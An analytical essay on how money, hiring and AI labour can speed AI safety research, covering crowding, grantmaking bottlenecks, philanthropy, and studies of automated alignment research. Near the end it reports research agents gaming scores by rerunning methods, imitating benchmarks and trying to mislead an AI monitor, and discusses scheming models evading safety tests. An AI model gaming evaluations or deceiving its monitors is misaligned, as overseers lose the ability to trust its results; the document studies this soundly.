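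Low estimates of $\lambda$ can also be misleading. *Estimating Idea Production* points out that when spending on research doubles, some of the money may go to higher wages instead of more research. The people a field adds may also be less productive than the people it already has. Either would lower the measured $\lambda$ even if no two teams did the same work. So a funder can't tell from a low $\lambda$ whether to coordinate projects better or to recruit more selectively.

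None of these numbers comes from AI safety. A value of 0.5 is a reasonable guess for illustration, but a conclusion that holds at 0.5 and fails at 0.3 or 0.9 is unreliable.

### Squeezing ten years of work into two

The uncertainty about $\lambda$ matters most when a field tries to make up for a short deadline by hiring. Suppose 100 people could do the job in ten years. With only two years left, a funder could pay for the same 1,000 person-years by employing 500 people. The table shows how much knowledge those 500 people would produce compared with the ten-year schedule, and how many people would be needed to match that schedule in two years. Every row assumes a depletion exponent $\varphi$ of 1 and a field that starts from nothing.

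| Crowding exponent λ | Knowledge from 500 people in two years | People needed to match the ten-year schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 53% | 312,500 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 2,500 |
| 0.75 | 82% | 855 |
| 1 | 100% | 500 |
| 1.4 | 138% | 316 |

At $\lambda = 0.5$, the field gains a third less knowledge from the same labour when the work is compressed into two years. Without depletion ($\varphi = 0$), each unit of progress would be as easy as the last, and the two-year schedule would yield only 45% as much knowledge as the longer one. The loss is smaller with depletion because the work left undone is mostly the hardest, which would have added relatively little per person-year anyway.

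Making up the loss takes much more labor than accepting it. At $\lambda = 0.5$, matching the ten-year schedule takes 2,500 people for two years, or 5,000 person-years instead of 1,000. At 0.2, it takes more than 300,000 people, which is effectively impossible for a field the size of AI safety. At 0.75 and above, compression carries little or no penalty in this model, and the main obstacles to catching up would be minimum durations and scarce supervisors, which the formula leaves out.

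By the same arithmetic, hiring steadily achieves more than hiring in a burst. If a funder can pay for 1,000 person-years over ten years but spends nothing until the last two, it loses a third of the result at $\lambda = 0.5$, even if it can find 500 equally able people then. However, as Ord argued, later work may be better aimed because people will know more about the systems that matter.

### An experiment with AI agents

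An experiment with AI agents can come closer than historical data to varying the number of researchers while holding everything else constant. Schmidgall and Moor (2025), in *AgentRxiv*, built automated laboratories, each a group of AI agents that read papers, ran experiments and wrote up the results. Every laboratory had the same goal of finding prompting methods that would raise a small language model's score on a set of 500 mathematics problems. The model scored 70.2% without these methods. The laboratories posted their papers on a shared server, where the others could read them immediately.

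| | One laboratory | Three laboratories in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 40 | 120 |
| Best score | 78.2% | 79.8% |
| Hours | 50.6 | 42.4, 57.3 and 64.0 |
| Cost | $92.0 | $279.6 |

Tripling the number of papers raised the improvement from 8.0 to 9.6 percentage points. The single laboratory paid about $12 for each point it gained, while the extra 1.6 points cost about $117 each. The three laboratories didn't finish their papers any sooner, partly because running all three at once strained the available computing power.

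The three laboratories did make progress sooner, reaching 76.2% after seven papers, while the single laboratory took 23. If that means seven papers from each, they had written 21 in total by then, so they did about as much work as the single laboratory in about a third of the time. On that reading, working in parallel wasted almost no effort at first, and most of the extra papers that added little came later.

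Schmidgall and Moor say that the laboratories sometimes ran overlapping experiments before they could see each other's results. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the poor return was due to duplication. That would require comparing the three laboratories with a single one that wrote 120 papers in sequence, and their single laboratory stopped at 40. It might also have gained little from the next 80 papers if the easy improvements had run out. The distinction may not matter much to a funder with a fixed deadline, though, who wants to know how much more three laboratories achieve than one in roughly the same time.

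The scores aren't very precise. A difference of 1.6 points is eight problems out of 500, and the best of 120 attempts will tend to beat the best of 40 by luck alone. Three more runs with a single laboratory averaged 77.4%, which makes the gain from parallel work look somewhat larger. The agents were also much weaker than current ones, and most AI safety questions don't have such an easily checked score.

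Schmidgall and Moor got a clearer result in the same study when they stopped a laboratory from reading its own earlier papers. It stalled below 74% after about ten papers, but reached 78.2% when it could read them. Being able to build on earlier results more than doubled the improvement. Groups lose this benefit when they work at the same time and can't yet read each other's findings.

### A few large teams or many small ones?

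A funder who has decided to add people can enlarge existing teams or create new ones. Brooks and Gunther give reasons to prefer new teams when the work divides easily. Some research on scientific papers suggests that small teams also do a different kind of work from large ones.

In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. They counted a work as *disruptive* if later work cited it without citing its sources, because it seemed to have replaced those sources, and as developing existing ideas if later work cited both. Smaller teams tended to be more disruptive, while larger teams did more to develop existing ideas. Most of the difference remained when the same people moved between small and large teams, so it wasn't just that original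 people prefer small groups.

If this holds in AI safety, the best team size depends on what the field lacks. Someone who thinks, like Soares, that alignment needs new concepts should want many small teams. Someone with two years left who wants to make existing monitors reliable might prefer a few larger ones.

But Alexander Petersen, Felber Arroyave and Fabio Pammolli (2025) showed in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* that the disruption score falls automatically as papers' reference lists get longer. Reference lists and teams both grew over the decades the 2019 study covers, so some of the apparent effect of team size could come from how the score is calculated. In their analysis, the negative relationship between team size and disruption was very small, and it became positive for teams of eight or more. A funder therefore shouldn't split up a team that works well in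 the hope of making it more original. The time and effort spent on coordination are a better reason to keep teams small, though this applies only where the members' work is tightly linked.

### When overlap is worth paying for

Duplicated work, which has counted as a loss so far, is wasted only if the first team's result was certain to be right. In AI safety it often isn't, and checking it may be worth more than producing a new result.

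Suppose half of all proposed monitors work, and a team's test of a monitor gives the right answer 80% of the time. A monitor that passes one test then has an 80% chance of working. If it also passes a test by a different team whose errors are independent, the chance rises to 94%. Passing a third independent test raises it to 98%. For a company about to rely on the monitor, the second test may be the most valuable project available, even though it would look like waste if we counted only new discoveries. The benefit disappears if both teams use the same faulty test, because the second result repeats the first team's error.

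Checks of this kind matter more in alignment than in most sciences, where experiments usually show fairly quickly who is right. Kidd notes that alignment research has little "ground truth" by comparison. Automated research needs these checks too. Some of the agents' papers in *AgentRxiv* reported results that didn't match the experiments, so people had to check the code and its output before they could count a score.

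Different approaches to the same problem can also be worth funding at the same time. If two monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss only 1%. If they miss the same actions, together they still miss 10%. Kidd similarly argues that research agendas should have "decorrelated failure modes", meaning that they shouldn't all fail for the same reason.

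The benefit of adding another approach depends on what it shares with the existing ones. Suppose three research agendas all rely on an assumption that has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, each has an independent 60% chance of success, and if it is false, they all fail. One agenda alone has a 30% chance of success, and the three together have a 47% chance that at least one succeeds. A fourth agenda of the same kind would raise this to 49%, and adding more could never raise it above 50%. An unrelated agenda with a 20% chance of success would instead raise it from 47% to 57%, about five times the gain from the fourth similar agenda, even though it is less likely to succeed on its own.

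Kidd treats a near deadline as a reason to run more research in parallel, since the existing teams might not have time to try the alternatives one by one. Parallel search helps only if each attempt can be finished in the time left.

But new people don't automatically bring new approaches. Research leads who learned from the same few mentors may share the same mistaken assumptions. Kidd wants trainees to absorb a mentor's way of thinking without deferring to it, and cites several MATS participants who usefully criticised their mentors' agendas. A funder who mainly wants independent approaches might still do better by funding a few leads who trained elsewhere, even if they make some errors that a mentor in the field would have caught.

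## How much time can money buy?

A donor can transfer a million dollars in a day, but the money does nothing for AI safety until someone spends it on work. A *grantmaker*, who chooses projects on the donor's behalf, has to find or think of a project, then judge whether it's worth funding. If no organisation exists to do the work, someone has to recruit a founder. The founder then has to hire researchers, rent computers and often persuade an AI company to give the team access to its models.

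Suppose a donor wants a new organisation to test whether companies' monitors catch harmful actions. The durations here are invented.

| Step | Ordinary budget | Much larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| Vet the idea and plan the organisation | 2 months | 2 months |
| Recruit a founder | 5 months | 4 months |
| Hire the first researchers | 6 months | 4 months |
| Rent computers | 1 month | 1 week |
| Negotiate access to models | 4 months | 4 months |
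| Get the first useful result | 6 months | 5 months |

The founder can rent computers and negotiate access while hiring, so the first result arrives after 2 + 5 + 6 + 6 = 19 months. The larger budget reduces this to 15 months. Paying even more to hire faster wouldn't help, because the researchers would have to wait for access to the models.

If the donor instead gave the money to an organisation that already tests monitors, nobody would have to look for a founder. Vetting would take one month, hiring three and research five, so there would be a result after nine months. With a deadline a year away, only the existing organisation could contribute something in time, however large the new one's budget.

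### Computers and access to models

Money buys time most directly when it pays for computers. The developers of Pythia-1B, a small language model, trained it on 64 processors in three days. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal et al., 2024) found a more efficient way to train the same model on four processors, but it took 18 days. A team that needs five such runs, each designed from the results of the last, would train for 90 days on four processors or 15 days on 64.

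Access to the most capable models depends more on permission than on price. Anyone can pay to send them questions, but their developers rarely let outsiders examine how they work inside. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues, argued that auditors who can only send questions will miss problems they could find with fuller access. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, warned that companies could suspend the accounts of researchers who test their safeguards, and proposed that companies promise not to punish good-faith research.

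A company could make that promise tomorrow at little expense, but a donor can't make it for the company, even with a billion dollars. Researchers can avoid the problem by studying models that anyone can download, which is enough for many experiments. But if a failure appears only in a company's most capable system, outsiders can't study it until the company gives them access.

### Why Coefficient Giving wants more grantmakers

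The funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, thinks a shortage of grantmakers is holding up a great deal of money. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026), a post by a staff member, said in May that the funder expected to make about $1 billion in AI grants that year with money from its main partner, Good Ventures, and was also advising dozens of other funders. A new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year, and possibly more than $100 million.

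Some of these grants renew funding for existing organisations or respond to applications. Coefficient Giving has shifted towards *active grantmaking*, in which its staff identify something the field lacks, recruit a founder to provide it and help the new organisation get started. This takes far more staff time per dollar, and Coefficient Giving had to close an open call for proposals to free staff for it. According to lukeprog, hiring one fewer grantmaker usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year.

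Funding a project a year late loses more of its output when the deadline is closer. Suppose a project takes a year to set up and then produces the same amount every year. With ten years left, the delay reduces its total output by a ninth. With three years left, the delay reduces it by half, and with two years left, the project produces nothing before the deadline.

These claims come from a job advertisement, and the $30 million is a projection of how much money a recruit would direct to projects. It is a poor measure of how much good the recruit would do, because other grantmakers or funders might have paid for some of the same projects.

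### Is there really a shortage?

The blogger Scott Alexander objected in the comments on lukeprog's post. He didn't understand why money had to wait when he could immediately name five organisations that could use an extra $10 million: Palisade, Apollo and METR, which study dangerous behaviour in AI systems; MATS; and Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI. He offered the list only as a proof of concept. Alexander has sometimes helped another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, choose its grants. It hires people temporarily, has them investigate for a month or two and gives away millions. He argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving should be able to do it too, and if it doesn't, the other fund should stop.

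He also doubted that the organisation would accept the people it was appealing to. He had the impression from an earlier exchange that grantmakers needed about six years of experience. If so, he thought, advertisements should include this requirement, because otherwise thousands of able people would apply for jobs they had no chance of getting.

In reply, lukeprog said that several of the organisation's grantmakers had joined straight from university and were soon granting large sums, though it could take on only as many beginners as its managers had time for. He declined to discuss Alexander's five organisations individually, but explained why a good one might still lack money. It might want to depend less on Coefficient Giving, or have good uses for more money, but not good enough to meet the funder's standard. It might also have found new uses for money since its last grant, or be waiting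 for staff to consider its renewal. Another commenter, Julia Wise, pointed out that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all of the five, most of them within the past year.

More grantmakers would shorten the queue and catch new opportunities sooner. They wouldn't help an organisation whose extra work falls below the standard, because the problem there is a low marginal return. lukeprog didn't say how many cases fell into each group, so outsiders can't tell how much of the money is unspent because there are too few grantmakers.

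Marcus Abramovitch made a different objection, based on a rough calculation. He extrapolated an earlier estimate to get about 1,400 people working full-time on AI safety and put the number of grantmakers at about 50, which makes 28 workers per grantmaker. If a typical organisation has ten people, each grantmaker would handle fewer than three organisations, and he expected them to manage many more. Many of the 1,400 also work for companies or governments and don't need grants, and renewing a well-known organisation's funding shouldn't take long.

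A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, writing personally as cb, replied that 1,400 was probably too low. cb thought it more useful to compare grantmakers with everyone who could work on AI safety if they had funding. Much of the job is bringing such people in, and renewals can take time because grantmakers advise organisations on hiring and strategy. Abramovitch wasn't convinced. He argued that if money is plentiful and projects are scarce, perhaps some grantmakers should leave to run projects themselves.

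Abramovitch's figures are hard to reconcile with the size of the budget. If one worker costs $200,000 a year including overheads, 28 workers cost $5.6 million. lukeprog expected a new grantmaker to direct more than five times that amount. At the same cost per worker, $1 billion would pay 5,000 people for a year, over three times Abramovitch's estimate of the whole field. Grants that cover several years or pay for computers explain some of the gap, and he may have undercounted the field. But the comparison suggests that spending this much money well requires organisations and jobs that don't exist yet, so the value of another grantmaker depends largely on whether active grantmaking works.

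In another comment, Aaron Scher said he thought the field had plenty of money and few strong applicants, and that it wasn't obvious whether hiring grantmakers was the right response. Active grantmaking might be the answer, but he expected it to be very hard and hadn't seen evidence that it succeeds often enough. lukeprog reported "strong success" without giving figures. Coefficient Giving could settle some of this by publishing how the organisations it helped create were doing after two years, compared with those that applied on their own.

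Several commenters asked why the funder didn't lower its standards for grants or staff. One posted a rejection email that mentioned over 1,500 applications for the advertised roles, although the funder had extended the deadline because it had too few. lukeprog said that few applicants tend to meet the standard and that managers' time is scarce. Julian Hazell, a former Coefficient Giving grantmaker, thought that funders had already become less thorough than a year before.

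How thoroughly to vet projects depends on how much time is left. Suppose careful vetting takes six months and picks projects that achieve 10 units a year, while quick vetting takes one month and picks projects that achieve 7. With two years left, a carefully chosen project achieves 15 units by the deadline and a quickly chosen one about 13. With one year left, they achieve 5 and about 6.4. Quick vetting is better in this example if the deadline is less than about a year and a half away. It would be worse whatever the deadline if it let through enough harmful projects, such as work that speeds up dangerous AI.

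### New money from Anthropic and OpenAI

Grantmakers may soon have far more money to give. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three large sources of donations, none of which is ready to spend. The company has put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, into a Public Benefit Fund, but hasn't said when the fund will start making grants. Employees have pledged about $23 billion in shares by one estimate, and the company's matching contributions would add about $53 billion. Most of these employees can't sell or give away their shares for up to 180 days after the sale. The seven founders have pledged 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the sale price. These pledges aren't legally binding, and the founders may have to wait until November 2027 to sell most of their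 shares.

Even after those dates, money can take a long time to reach a working organisation. Donors often give shares to a donor-advised fund, an account from which they recommend grants later. These funds have no annual payout requirement. Much of the money will also go to other causes. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that charities working on extreme poverty and animal welfare are preparing for donations too. It quotes Kumar Garg, whose organisation matches donors with scientific projects, as saying that spending philanthropic money well is hard and doesn't happen automatically.

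The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, shows how far spending can lag behind wealth. At the end of 2025 it had about $167 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to shares, but it had granted only about $41 million that year, according to the New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It had also promised $25 billion for health research and reducing the risks of AI, though the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *OpenAI awards $40.5M to a wide range of nonprofits* (2025) noted that it hadn't said how quickly it would spend the money.

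Its grants have since grown quickly. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in December that the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million (*OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构*, 2026). At that rate of approval, $25 billion would last almost 17 years. The foundation began with medical research in April (Zaremba, *Resilience in the age of AI*) and turned to AI risks only after starting a programme on jobs. Its first grants for AI risks came to more than $130 million, according to Blockchain.News (*OpenAI Foundation Launches $130M AI resilience push*, 2026). They cover biological and cyber defence, the effects of AI on young people, and the safety of AI models.

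### A scenario with a $20 billion backlog

Pierre Chuzeville's *AI safety philanthropic capital* (July 2026), published before Anthropic's share sale, uses a model to estimate how much of this money AI safety could use. The model starts from the wealth of Anthropic's founders and the OpenAI Foundation, then estimates how much they could sell, how much they would give away each year and what share would go to AI safety, narrowly defined. It compares the result with how much the field could absorb.

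In the main scenario, funding rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to a target of $6.84 billion in 2028, then stays roughly level. But the field can use only $0.92 billion (13%) of the 2028 money well, and its capacity doesn't catch up with the target until 2033. By then, about $20 billion has either been delayed or gone into increasing the field's capacity. If transformative AI arrived in 2030, a large part of the money would still be unspent.

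All of these figures depend on one author's assumptions. Chuzeville calls the model a scenario, not a forecast, and says it depends on share prices, when owners can sell and what they choose to support. Its jump in 2028 comes from assuming both sources become available that year. The backlog also depends on capacity growth, which averages about 49% a year between 2028 and 2035 in the model. If capacity grew at 26% a year, as the number of senior researchers did in an earlier example, it wouldn't reach the target until 2037.

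The scenario's starting capacity may be too low, however. Coefficient Giving alone expected to make about $1 billion in AI grants in 2026, which is more than the scenario assumes the whole field can use well in 2028. Some of those grants may fund work outside the scenario's narrow definition, and the recipients may not use all the money well. But if capacity in 2028 were $2 billion and grew at 49% a year, it would reach the target in 2032, and the backlog would be about $11 billion instead of $20 billion. The scenario is therefore weaker evidence for the size of the gap than for the claim that money can arrive faster than organisations can grow.

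### When money raises pay

Money that funders manage to spend may still buy less research than they expect. Most research spending pays salaries, and if few people are qualified for the jobs, employers with larger budgets bid against each other for the same staff. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), the economist Austan Goolsbee found that US government research spending significantly raised scientists' pay, especially in fields close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He concluded that estimates that ignored this increase could overstate the effect of research spending by 30 to 50%.

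The size of the effect depends on how many more people join when pay rises. Suppose a 1% rise in pay brings in $\varepsilon$% more staff, and a donor doubles the budget for salaries. Then

$$\text{pay rises by a factor of } 2^{1/(1+\varepsilon)}, \qquad \text{staff by a factor of } 2^{\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)}$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, pay rises by 59% and the number of staff by only 26%. With a crowding exponent of 0.5, the extra staff would raise yearly output by 12%. If $\varepsilon$ is 2, the number of staff rises by 59%.

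Hiring senior AI safety researchers probably resembles Goolsbee's case most closely, because nobody can train many more of them within a year or two. Safety organizations can recruit engineers from a much larger industry, so higher salaries should attract more of them. The effect also weakens over time, as high pay persuades more students to enter the field. Some raises may also keep safety researchers from leaving, which can be as useful as hiring new ones.

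Goolsbee pointed out that higher pay also affects employers that receive none of the new money. If a donor doubles salaries at one safety organisation, others may lose staff or have to match the higher pay. The field's spending would then rise much more than the amount of work it does.

### What happened after the NIH doubled its budget

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most of the country's university medical research, is an example of what happens when rapid funding growth stops. Congress doubled the NIH's budget from $13.6 billion in 1998 to about $27 billion in 2003, then almost stopped increasing it. Universities had built laboratories and hired researchers, who now applied for their own grants. The success rate for research project grant applications fell from about 31% in 1998 to about 20% in 2006.

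Part of this squeeze arose because existing grants take up more of a budget when it stops growing. Suppose each grant lasts four years and costs the same every year. While the budget grows by 15% a year, which doubles it in about five years, 30% of it is available for new grants. In the first year without growth, grants from the previous three years take up 80% of the budget, leaving 20% for new ones. Money for new grants falls by a third in a single year, even though the budget hasn't shrunk.

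Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen examined the episode in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (2009). They recommended increasing research budgets gradually, because both sudden growth and a sudden stop force institutions and researchers to make costly adjustments. They were particularly concerned about young scientists, whose careers depend on winning a first grant.

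AI safety has the same weakness, since it trains people who will need funding later and relies heavily on a few donors. One such donor, the FTX Future Fund, used Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency wealth to make large AI safety grants in 2022, then collapsed abruptly that November. Donations from Anthropic shares could be unstable too. Canelakes calculates that the combined value of the company's fund, its employees' pledges and the matching shares fell from $156 billion to $144 billion in four days.

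A fixed deadline weakens the case for gradual growth. If transformative AI arrives in two years, a funding crisis in year four doesn't matter, and holding back money to prevent it would waste time that could go to research. If it arrives in ten years, a crisis in year four could drive out researchers just as they become able to supervise others. A funder who doesn't know the date could keep enough in reserve to support existing staff for a few years and spend the rest sooner.

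### Why hurried growth costs more

Even with guaranteed funding, an organisation that grows in a hurry usually gets less for its money. *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage* (1989), by the business strategy researchers Ingemar Dierickx and Karel Cool, explains why a company can't quickly copy a rival's reputation or expertise by spending more. Such assets build up over time, and building them faster costs more. For example, a business student may not learn as much in one year as in two, even with twice as much of everything except time. Dierickx and Cool called this effect *time compression diseconomies*.

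Suppose an organisation of 20 people wants to hire another 40, and the disruption from hiring costs $1,000 times the square of the number of people hired in a year. Hiring 10 people a year for four years would cost $400,000 in disruption. Hiring all 40 in one year would cost $1.6 million, four times as much.

Dierickx and Cool gave an argument with examples but didn't measure the effect, so we can't tell from their work how steeply costs rise in AI safety. Research judgement and trust seem most like the assets they had in mind. A government is unlikely to rely on an auditor founded last month, however well paid its staff are, because officials need to see how it handles several difficult cases. Computers are much less like this, since a thousand processors work the same whether an organisation bought them over a year or in a week.

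They also argued that some assets are easier to add to when an organisation already has a lot of them. A respected research group, for example, attracts good applicants, whose work adds to its reputation. This is another reason existing organisations may use a sudden increase in funding better than new ones, at least until they grow too fast to manage.

### Paying to run steps at the same time

Operation Warp Speed is the strongest example of money buying time. The US government launched it in May 2020 to speed up Covid-19 vaccines, and regulators authorised the first vaccine that December. Vaccine makers normally finish one stage of testing before paying for the next, and don't mass-produce a vaccine until they know it works. Warp Speed committed more than $10 billion, part of which paid companies to manufacture doses while large trials were still running. It also backed several vaccines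 based on different technologies, so one failure wouldn't stop the programme.

The US government accepted that it would lose money on some of the vaccines. It agreed to pay Sanofi and GSK up to $2.1 billion, but in December 2020 they postponed their vaccine because it worked poorly in older people, and it missed the first US vaccination campaign. Spending on a vaccine that came too late would have been a serious waste in an ordinary programme, but during a pandemic, delaying vaccination by a few months could have cost far more.

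A safety funder can take the same kind of risk. Suppose testing a new monitor takes six months, and preparing companies to use it takes four months and costs $2 million. Doing one after the other would take ten months, which is too long if the deadline is eight months away. If the companies prepare during the test, they can start using the monitor after six months. If the monitor has an even chance of failing the test, the expected waste is $1 million, which is reasonable if a working monitor would be worth much more than $2 million. Funders could also pay to train auditors before a law requires audits.

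Warp Speed still couldn't remove every wait. Regulators wanted at least half of the participants in a large trial to be followed for two months after their final dose, and money couldn't shorten that wait. Production was slow too. The US Government Accountability Office reported that companies had released about 64 million doses by the end of January 2021, and that limited factory capacity, supply problems and shortages of skilled workers made it hard to produce more.

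The programme also had advantages that much of AI safety lacks. It could rely on years of earlier research and on large companies that already knew how to run trials. Everyone agreed on what a vaccine had to do, and a trial could show whether it worked. Within AI safety, monitoring and computer security come closest to these conditions, and work on a new theory of alignment is furthest from them.

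Part of Warp Speed needed very little judgement about whom to fund. Pfizer took no development money from the programme. It signed a $1.95 billion contract for 100 million doses, and the government would pay only after regulators had authorised the vaccine and Pfizer had delivered the doses. A safety funder could in the same way promise to pay a set price for, say, a monitor that passes an independent test. This would take less of a grantmaker's time per dollar, although someone would have to design a test that companies couldn't pass with a useless monitor. Small teams would also need money up front, because a promise of payment in three years wouldn't help them hire anyone now.

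## Can AI research labour lift these limits before the deadline?

AI systems already do some alignment research, and several of the limits on adding people don't apply to them. A graduate needs years to become a senior researcher, but a company that has trained one capable AI system can run a thousand copies as soon as it has the computers. The copies can work day and night, and they may think faster than any person. *Automated alignment research*, in which AI systems propose, run or evaluate the work, could therefore give the field a lot of extra labour shortly before the deadline, when it's too late to train more people.

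How much time this saves on a project depends on how long the rest of the project takes. Suppose a project takes 12 months: six of thinking and coding, four of experiments and two of review by people. If AI does the thinking and coding ten times as fast, the project takes 0.6 + 4 + 2 = 6.6 months, so it finishes only 1.8 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, even instant thinking and coding would only make it twice as fast. A further tenfold speed-up of thinking and coding would save about two weeks, while halving the time for experiments would save two months.

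If the deadline is eight months away, the team can finish this project only with AI. If it's 12 months away, the team could finish it without AI. Even with AI, though, the team couldn't also finish a second project of the same kind that builds on the first, because the two would take 13.2 months.

AI labour doesn't stop depletion, since extra work of any kind uses up the best problems sooner. If AI makes the total effort ten times as large and returns are logarithmic, the next hour of work adds a tenth as much progress as before. But if an hour of AI work is as good as a person's and costs a twentieth as much, it would still buy twice as much progress per dollar as human work did before the increase.

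Crowding takes a different form among AI agents. Copies of one system don't need meetings and can read each other's results immediately, as the agents in *AgentRxiv* did, but they also share biases, as Trammell noted. Funders should be able to turn money into work faster, because renting computers is much quicker than hiring people. The shortage of senior researchers may get worse, though, if each of them has to choose questions for hundreds of agents and judge their results.

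### Ten alignment failures with a score to aim at

In August 2026 Anthropic published Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a detailed test of this kind of labour. They set AI agents to work on ten known failures, such as deception. They chose failures that already had public *benchmarks*, standard tests that score a model's behaviour.

For each failure, four agents surveyed the literature. Five more, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the survey and the other agents' results, chose a training method and wrote a short paper describing it. An AI monitor rejected the method if the code didn't match the paper or broke the rules, for instance by training on benchmark questions or copying a stronger model's behaviour. If the method passed, the agent used it to train a small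 model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program scored the model, and the agent posted the result to a shared forum and started again.

The study scored each method by how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result it closed. Each method had to improve three to five benchmarks at once, and the study combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean so that a method couldn't score well while neglecting one. Closing 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third gives a score of 40%, whereas an ordinary average would give 57%. A method failed outright if it clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

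| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed by the best method | Hours until the agents beat the best human idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure of the goal | 96% | 0 |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false under pressure | 82% | 9.7 |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document | 79% | 2.8 |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a disguised harmful request | 67% | 14.5 |
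| Social bias | Lets a person's group affect its answer | 60% | 6.7 |
| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information | 57% | no human ideas |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful steps to gain an advantage | 41% | 3.5 |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source doesn't support | 40% | no human ideas |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% | no human ideas |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 7.4 |

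The human ideas came from 28 researchers, who had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each published on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea and submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results. Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers on such tasks.

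Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair to the researchers. Each researcher proposed a method without seeing how it performed, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods for each failure and kept the best. For three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without harming the model's other abilities, but a second attempt might have worked for some of them.

Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also makes the winner look better than it is. If all 150 methods were equally good and the noise had a standard deviation of 3 points, the top score would be about 8 points too high. That would be almost a third of the 26% for sycophancy, but a tenth of the 82% for deception.

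The methods also did well on tests that the agents hadn't aimed at, which is stronger evidence that they work. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method improved on the original model's score on a hidden benchmark. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and the tests covered only the same ten failures.

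Of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed, Chen and colleagues excluded 39 (2.4%) for cheating. In 26 cases an agent reran an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. In ten it built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the monitor (some agents did more than one of these). The study reported none of the 39 among its best methods. But the 2.4% includes only cheating that another AI system caught, and Chen and colleagues say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

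They also warn that the results may not extend to failures without a good benchmark, or to models that go through extensive further training. Research would also be slower if each trial took longer. With about 150 methods and five agents, each agent ran some 30 trials, which took about 15 hours of training. If a failure appeared only after an agent had worked for a week, 30 trials in sequence would take 30 weeks. Thirty agents could run 150 week-long trials in five weeks, but each would have only five chances to learn from the results.

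Learning from earlier results seems to have helped. When Chen and colleagues stopped the agents working on sycophancy from reading each other's results, the best method closed 17% of the gap instead of 23%. They ran each version only once, so the difference could be due to chance.

### When there is no score to aim at

Chen and colleagues chose measurable failures partly because of an argument that Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues made in May 2026 about *hard-to-supervise tasks*. These tasks have no clear criteria of success, and human judgement on them is systematically unreliable. One example is deciding what an experiment on a weak model implies about a much stronger one. Another is combining many such findings to estimate whether the next model is *scheming*, meaning that it covertly pursues a hidden goal.

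They argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if no AI system sabotages the research. Developers train AI systems partly to produce work that people approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Copies of the same system share their training, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. They also produce so much work that people have to check it quickly. In alignment, a company might discover an error only after deploying a dangerous model.

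Small errors in individual studies could add up to a misleading safety assessment. Suppose there is an even chance that a new model is unsafe, and AI agents run ten tests on it. A safe model passes every test, and an unsafe one has a 50% chance of passing each. If the tests are independent and the model passes all ten, the chance that it's unsafe falls to 0.1%. But suppose all ten tests rely on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and that if it's false, an unsafe model passes every test. Then, if the model passes all ten, the chance that it's unsafe is still 9%.

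Running a thousand more tests of the same kind would barely change that 9%, but halving the chance that the assumption is false would reduce it to about 5%. So once AI makes tests easy to run, checking what the tests have in common may be far more useful than running another one.

Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research also contains shared errors. They give reasons to expect more in AI research but don't measure the difference. Their argument is compatible with Chen and colleagues' results, because an agent can be very good at raising a score people have chosen even when nobody knows how well that score applies to a future model.

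Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested what agents do without such a score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data no longer resembles a model's training data. For each question, an agent had six days to find an answer and write a paper, with $3,000 for using AI models and extra money for processors. Researchers who had written the original papers graded the results.

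The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that had beaten 28 researchers' ideas in the Anthropic study, though with different supporting software. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computer set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments without engineering help. But the graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

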